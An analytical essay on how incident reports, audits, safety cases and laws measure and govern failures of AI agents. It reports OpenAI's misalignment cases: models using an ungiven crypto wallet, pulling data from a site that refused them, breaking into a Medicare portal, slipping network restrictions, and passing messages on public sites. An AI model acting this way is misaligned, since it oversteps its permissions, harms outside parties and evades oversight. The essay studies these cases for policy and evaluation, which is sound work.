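Companies can see much more of their agents' behaviour than users can, but they choose what to publish. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six cases on 16 September 2026. The company prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). This rule is sensible for sharing lessons, but 500 repeats of a known failure might produce only one report. OpenAI warned against treating the reports as evidence of how often misalignment occurs, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

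By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most happened in May or June but came to light months later. On 26 June, for example, a model came across a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. In its reasoning, the model described the money as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September.

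In another case, which OpenAI marked as critical, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. OpenAI did not name the website, so someone compiling a catalogue can't easily tell whether another source has reported the same event.

When failures take about three months to discover, a list made in October will be missing many from August and September, so the dates of the cases are weak evidence that OpenAI's agents improved after the spring. They may have improved, since OpenAI has blocked models from the live internet during training and testing. Detection may also have become faster. Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile*, a Romanian report, describes a model that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September through a gap in its network restrictions. A monitor flagged it in about 15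 minutes. That is encouraging, but the list would not yet include recent failures that the monitors missed.

Global News reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had published them. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of agents accessing outside systems. The length of each company's list depends on how hard it searched and how much it chose to publish. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* welcomed OpenAI's reporting process but noted that it is still internal and voluntary.

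### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands on the server, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

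Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
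| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Australia's own systems had not detected the breach. OpenAI found it in a review of billions of old runs, begun after the attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, the Medicare breach might never have become public. The Agent Incident Registry stopped collecting on 5 September, so it could not have included the breach, although OpenAI had by then known about it for more than three weeks.

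According to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable because a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. But Services Australia confirmed the weakness within four days of noticing the email, and an earlier warning would have let it save its records and start repairs sooner. OpenAI also sent the notice to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours.

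### Pooling reports from the people affected

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking the people affected by an AI system to report problems with it. An administrator, such as the developer, a regulator or a hospital that uses the system, would pool the reports over time and act on worrying patterns. Most incident databases collect separate news events about many systems. Reports about one system are easier to combine because they may share a cause.

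In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. Users reported the problem informally by posting examples on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Dai and colleagues point out that the problem affected nearly everyone and made for amusing posts. A fault that delays refunds for a few customers would attract much less attention, so it needs a dedicated place for reports.

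Medicine has long had such systems. Britain's Yellow Card scheme lets patients report suspected reactions to medicines, and the American VAERS system collects reports of health problems after vaccination. A single report proves little, because people also fall ill for unrelated reasons. But an unusual number of similar reports can prompt a study, as happened with heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination.

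Drug regulators can look for possible side effects without knowing how many people took a drug, by comparing the mix of complaints. A shop could do the same with its AI agent. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 complaints about the old version were about promised refunds that never arrived, compared with 30 of the 200 complaints about the new version. The share has risen from 2% to 15%, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how many customers each version served. However, a news story about missing refunds could produce the same change. And if every kind of fault became more common by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and the comparison would not reveal the increase.

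People notice problems that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. But somebody harmed by an agent may not know an agent was involved. The shop could put a reference number in every email its agent sends, so that it can trace a complaint to the right log and version of the agent.

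### What a denominator would require

To turn reports into a failure rate, the administrator needs to know how many opportunities for failure there were. For wrong refunds, that means counting refunds rather than conversations, separately for each version of the agent. For unauthorised access during OpenAI's tests, it means knowing how many runs gave a model a way to reach outside systems and how many of them the company searched. OpenAI would also have to count every incident that met a fixed definition, including repeats that taught it nothing new.

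The administrator must also estimate how many failures go unreported. Suppose the shop makes 40,000 refunds and receives 12 reports of wrong ones, an error rate of 0.03%. If people notice half of the wrong refunds and report a tenth of those they notice, 12 reports imply 240 wrong refunds, and the true rate is 0.6%.

The shop can check this by auditing a random sample of refunds. If it examines 1,000 and finds six errors, the estimated error rate is 0.6%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 1.3%. That would mean about 240 wrong refunds overall, of which the 12 reports would cover only 5%. If reports double the following month, another audit can help show whether the agent got worse or customers became more willing to report. That audit may need to be larger, since samples of 1,000 could easily miss a doubling of the error rate. Reports remain useful even with regular audits, because a customer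 can describe a kind of failure that the auditor didn't know to look for.

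## What evidence should be required for which decision

How much evidence a decision needs depends on which claim it rests on and on what happens if that claim is false. An audit may put the refund agent's error rate at 0.6%, but the shop also needs to know what an error costs before deciding whether to keep using the agent. That rate is probably fine if a wrong refund costs 60 dollars, but it would be ruinous if the agent also updates suppliers' bank details and one wrong change can send 50,000 dollars to a fraudster.

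### Matching the evidence to the claim

Zhu and Cai argue that evidence is strong or weak only for a particular claim. A developer's safety report is good evidence of how a system works and which tests the developer ran, but poor evidence of reliability, because it often omits denominators. Similarly, a button that lets a person take over from an agent doesn't prove that anyone has effective control.

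*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) turns this idea into rules that software can apply. A claim about an agent's behaviour must cite something the agent did, such as a tool call or a changed record. A customer's message containing a hidden instruction is evidence of an attempted attack, not evidence that the agent obeyed it. If several AI judges agree that the agent broke a rule, their agreement is enough to refer the release to a person for review, but not to block it automatically. Bousetouane's employer, ProofAgent.ai, publishes the software that applies these rules.

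Under these rules, one directly observed breach counts as proof even if it never recurs in later tests. This suits live agents, since nobody can repeat the original episode. The rule for indirect signs of a breach is less suitable because it requires a sign to recur in every retest. A sign that recurs 80% of the time has an 80% chance of passing one retest but only a 33% chance of passing five, so an evaluator who runs more retests is less likely to prove the breach. Requiring a minimum rate of recurrence instead would avoid this.

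One success is enough to show that an agent can do something, provided the agent can't edit the record of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The company has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. Weak evidence can therefore trigger precautions, which is sensible when a mistake would be permanent, but it would not justify giving the agent the job.

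Establishing a cause usually requires reruns, so without them a shop should avoid decisions that depend on knowing the cause. If it can't tell whether an overpayment came from a new price format or from the model, it can make the payment program refuse any refund above the order price, which blocks such overpayments in either case. But the decision to lift a suspension after a repair does depend on whether the repair worked, as Waymo's return to the freeways showed.

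Most tests don't provide the counts needed to calculate an error rate in real use. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, summarises how OpenAI now uses different kinds of evaluation. Fixed tests compare one generation of models with the next. Adversarial audits, in which AI agents search for violations, find failures that the fixed tests miss, but the results depend on the auditors' methods and resources and don't show how common a failure is. That leaves monitoring of real use as the way to estimate error rates. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models that reasoned more about oversight obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

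For most everyday decisions the shop needs to compare the agent with its clerks, because somebody has to handle the complaints. A randomised trial can provide that comparison, but an agent with a lower average error rate can still have a worse worst case. Suppose clerks make a 60-dollar mistake in 2% of refunds, which costs an average of 1.20 dollars per refund. The agent makes the same mistake in only 0.5% of refunds, but once in 20,000 refunds it makes one that costs 50,000 dollars. Its mistakes cost an average of 2.80 dollars per refund, more than twice as much as the clerks'. A trial with 2,300 refunds in each group would have only an 11% chance of including the expensive mistake, so the agent would most likely look better.

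The claim that severe harm is rare therefore needs evidence of another kind. How much depends on the size of the harm.

### How the demand rises with the stakes

If an action earns a shop 5 dollars when it succeeds and costs it 50,000 dollars when it fails, the shop breaks even at a failure rate p of about one in 10,000, where 5 × (1 − p) = 50,000 × p. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below this takes about 30,000 independent actions without a failure. In general, the number needed is roughly three times the cost of a failure divided by the value of a success.

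| Cost of one failure | Break-even failure rate | Failure-free actions needed | Time at 1,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 1 in 13 | 38 | About an hour |
| $3,000 | 1 in 600 | 1,800 | 2 days |
| $50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| $5 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 8 years |

These are minimum figures, because an agent at the break-even rate earns the shop nothing, and correlated failures raise the number of actions needed. The calculation also doesn't apply when a failure would bankrupt the shop, because a shop worth a million dollars can't survive a 5-million-dollar loss and earn the money back over the next million actions.

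Comparing the agent with clerks can lower the requirement. If clerks make the 50,000-dollar mistake once in 5,000 actions and the agent saves 5 dollars per action, the agent is worthwhile at any failure rate up to three in 10,000. Showing that the agent's rate is within this limit takes only 10,000 actions without a failure, provided the shop knows its clerks' rate.

Estimates of the damage from a failure should include harm to outsiders. If the company that runs the agent bears only a tenth of the damage and counts only its own losses, it will conclude that it needs only a tenth of the evidence. This is a good reason not to leave the calculation entirely to the company.

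Collecting the evidence is also risky, because these are live actions. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that the shop loses 50,000 dollars within the first 1,000 actions. It is usually better to reduce the cost of failures first. Suppose a clerk checks each action at a cost of 1 dollar and catches 95% of the failures before they do harm. The shop then earns 4 dollars per action and breaks even at a failure rate of one in 625. Showing that the agent's failure rate is below that takes about 1,900 actions instead of 30,000.

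The shop also has to show that the clerk catches 95% of the agent's errors. It can test this by planting errors among the actions the clerk checks. If the clerk catches 59 out of 59, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the catch rate is above 95%. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, since a clerk who spots an absurd amount may still miss a plausible wrong account number. A small shop can still manage 59 planted errors and 1,900 checked actions, and most of the mistakes along the way cost little.

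If even this isn't possible, the shop should not give the agent the power to take the action. Under Zhu and Cai's version of this principle, which they call "justified delegation", an operator expands what an agent may do only when evidence shows that the agent's authority is limited, that people can trace its actions, detect its failures and recover from them, and that human control suits the task. They offer this as a rule of thumb, not a certifiable score.

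### Safety cases

When no single test can support a decision, a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written safety cases.

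For the refund agent, the main claim might be that the agent can lose at most 10,000 dollars before somebody notices, and can't expose customers' data. The shop could support it with five smaller claims:

1. The agent can pay only from an account that holds 10,000 dollars and doesn't refill. The evidence is the bank's settings and a failed attempt to overdraw the account.
2. The payment program refuses any refund above the order price. Engineers verify the code and submit requests that it should reject.
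3. The agent can't open the full customer list. A tester tries to open it with the agent's password.
4. Fewer than 1% of refunds are wrong. An auditor rechecks a random sample.
5. The shop notices a wrong refund within two weeks. Staff plant some and measure how long it takes.

The first three claims concern conventional software, so the shop can check them before the agent handles any complaints. Only the fourth depends on how the model behaves, and if it is wrong, the first claim still caps the loss. For actions that nobody can undo, the main advantage of this structure is that the claims about severe harm don't depend on the model.

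An argument that depends on all its parts is weaker than any one of them. If the shop is 95% confident in each of the five claims and the main claim depends on all of them, its confidence in the main claim could be as low as 75%. It should therefore prefer arguments in which one safeguard can fail without making the others fail.

A safety case also has to state what would make it invalid. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's severe risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that justification. Its framework covers only severe harms, such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident. Most of the failures a shop worries about are less severe, but the shop can still copy the practice. Installing a new model would invalidate the fourth claim until the next audit. A single successful payment above the order price would disprove the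 second claim, and the shop should then stop all refunds immediately.

It helps to write these conditions down before the evidence arrives. If OpenAI's tests had rested on a safety case claiming that agents couldn't reach outside systems, the security alert in June would have cast doubt on that claim, and somebody would have had to restore confidence in it before the tests continued. This is easier to see in hindsight, but a rule set in advance can improve such judgments.

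The main danger with a safety case is that the people who write it usually want the system to be approved. A British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that its safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. One partial remedy is a second team whose job is to find flaws in the argument. Another is live data, because an audit can contradict a claim that everybody in the company believes.

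### Who should have to prove what

OpenAI has long argued for releasing AI gradually and learning from its use. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare AI to cars, saying that societies made driving safe enough for wide use with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, without stopping people from driving. The case for gradual release is now stronger in one respect. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often recognise tests, so some failures will appear only in use.

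Learning from failures works when the early ones are visible and do limited harm. A car crash usually harms a few people in one place, whereas thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake on the same day. Releasing an agent to 1% of customers reduces the number of failures but doesn't make the worst one less severe. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, before any release to customers, so a plan that treats testing as a harmless first stage would not have prevented it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack entirely foreseeable because OpenAI chose a flawed test environment.

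Others would put the burden of proof on the developer before release. The developer has the model, the logs and the money for testing, while much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. When the evidence is unclear, it seems fair to make the developer investigate further, since it is able to and gains from the release. Drug companies already work under such a rule.

No developer could show before release that an agent's disaster rate is below one in a billion, so requiring that proof would block even agents that make fewer mistakes than the people they replace. It is much more reasonable to require the developer to prove a limit on the damage. For example, a bank can show that an account holds only 10,000 dollars, which limits the loss even though nobody can prove in advance that the agent will never try to empty the account.

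A third position is that governments should act before the evidence is complete. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding a high standard of evidence for regulation leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Waiting has consequences, because the companies' products stay in use in the meantime.

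The case for acting before the evidence is complete is strongest for harm that can't be undone, because waiting for evidence that such harm happens often means letting it happen. But a hasty rule may do little good and be hard to remove. Bengio and colleagues call this tradeoff the "evidence dilemma". Governments can reduce it by starting with measures that are easy to reverse, such as California's freeway ban on Waymo, which the state can lift when better evidence arrives. However, if the cars turn out to be safer than human drivers on freeways, keeping them off causes some crashes.

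In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani and colleagues respond to the lack of evidence by arguing that policy should produce evidence as well as follow it. Policy could, for example, encourage tests before release, require companies to disclose more, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers who look for faults. The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, because Casper and colleagues also want early regulation to focus on finding and studying risks.

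Requiring records will not prevent the first irreversible failure, but it makes a second less likely and is less burdensome than most other rules. For agents whose mistakes are small and visible, a staged release with good records seems sufficient. If a single action could do severe and permanent harm, the developer should first have to prove that something other than the model limits the damage, and regulators should ask for that proof before anyone is harmed.

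### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest duties. It will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use and report serious incidents to national authorities. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the main rules for these systems, including some of the most relevant duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the main rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. The postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system, so the monitoring and reporting duties have little to apply to in practice before those dates.

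The refund agent would probably never count as high-risk, but an AI job interviewer would. The Commission's draft guidance indicates that leaving the final decision to a human recruiter doesn't by itself change that. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that providers no longer have to follow an official template for their monitoring plans, which saves paperwork but will make it harder to compare companies' monitoring.

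Duties for the developers of general-purpose models were not postponed, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) points out. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice as a way of showing that they comply. The code's safety chapter, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets deadlines for a first report that start when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

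- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A final report, with an analysis of the causes, must follow within 60 days of the developer resolving the incident.

These deadlines are much shorter than the delay in the Medicare case, where OpenAI took at least 29 days from recording the breach to notifying the Australian agency. But a report under the code would have gone to European officials, not to the agency whose server the agent had entered. The deadlines also start only once the developer is aware of an incident, so they wouldn't have shortened the weeks before anyone looked, though the code does require developers to search for incidents in press reports, social media and databases. None of the nine items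 in the code's reports is a count of the runs or users that could have been affected, so even full compliance wouldn't produce a failure rate.

Under the code, rigorous evaluations should also be reproducible and predict behaviour outside the test. For agents, both are hard to achieve with a single test, because sandbox tests are easy to repeat but live runs are closer to real use. A developer can meet both requirements reasonably well by using sandbox tests for reproducibility and live runs to predict real-world behaviour, and by documenting how the sandbox differs from reality. This documentation also counts under the code as one way to show that a test is relevant.

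Under the code, developers choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they do so in advance, so that they can't relax the standard just before a release.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test meant to provoke such deception. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition.

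The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty under California's law at a million dollars per violation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a very low floor, since a company basically has to adopt a plan of its own choice and be honest about it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI urged the state in August to add rules to the law.

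When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, it relied on more general law, citing public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Attorney General Bonta referred to 80 known incidents, whereas OpenAI had published 19 cases a month earlier, though the two may be counting differently. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

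The American federal government relies on voluntary measures. The AI Risk Management Framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 advises organisations to plan how they will monitor a system after release, collect feedback from users, override the system and respond to incidents. It sets no failure rate or reporting deadline.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December to check their controls, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start before they have a common standard to audit against.

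OpenAI has chosen four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training. This should provide much better evidence about safeguards than outsiders have had, since OpenAI promises access to source code, training data and monitoring systems. But OpenAI's assurance that the assessors are independent would be easier to accept if someone else had appointed them.

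### Disclosing harmless misbehaviour

After outsiders discovered its agents' posts on the German wiki, OpenAI promised a standard for disclosing misalignment. The standard it published on 16 September 2026 applies only to OpenAI. Any employee can now flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to make it public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish ready cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

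The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, a category meant particularly for incidents involving third parties. This category has no deadline, even though it covers the cases most important to outsiders. Complex cases take longer to investigate, but OpenAI could still commit to a short first notice and add the explanation later, as the European code requires.

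The industry still has no common standard. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI calls its framework a first step and plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

The wiki episode is a good test of these rules because the agents did something nobody had authorised but caused no serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that the episode fits none of the European code's categories cleanly. The agents wrote on a site open to the public, so it is hard to call this a cybersecurity breach.

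| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Would it have required disclosure of the wiki episode? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, incident reports for high-risk systems | First applies in practice in December 2027 | No, because it caused none of the listed harms |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk |
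| OpenAI's own framework | Voluntary | It covers such cases, but OpenAI decides whether to publish |

OpenAI's framework covers this kind of behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes one of the first six cases as models using a software repository as a message board, which is much the same behaviour on a different site.

The legal rules define incidents mainly by harm, so they leave out harmless violations. The European code asks for data on near misses only when a developer can connect them to a serious incident it is already reporting. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries routinely collect data on near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Harmless violations are valuable evidence because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. For example, the wiki agents and the Hugging Face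 agents both found places their developer had not provided where they could exchange messages.

A rule could cover these episodes if it applied whenever an agent acted without permission, whether or not it did harm. Publishing a full report on every violation would overwhelm companies and regulators, so developers could report most violations only as counts. Each quarter, a developer would state how many runs it searched and in how many it found an agent writing somewhere it had no permission to write. If the rate rose from 1 to 20 per 100,000 runs searched with the same method, a regulator could ask why before anybody was hurt.
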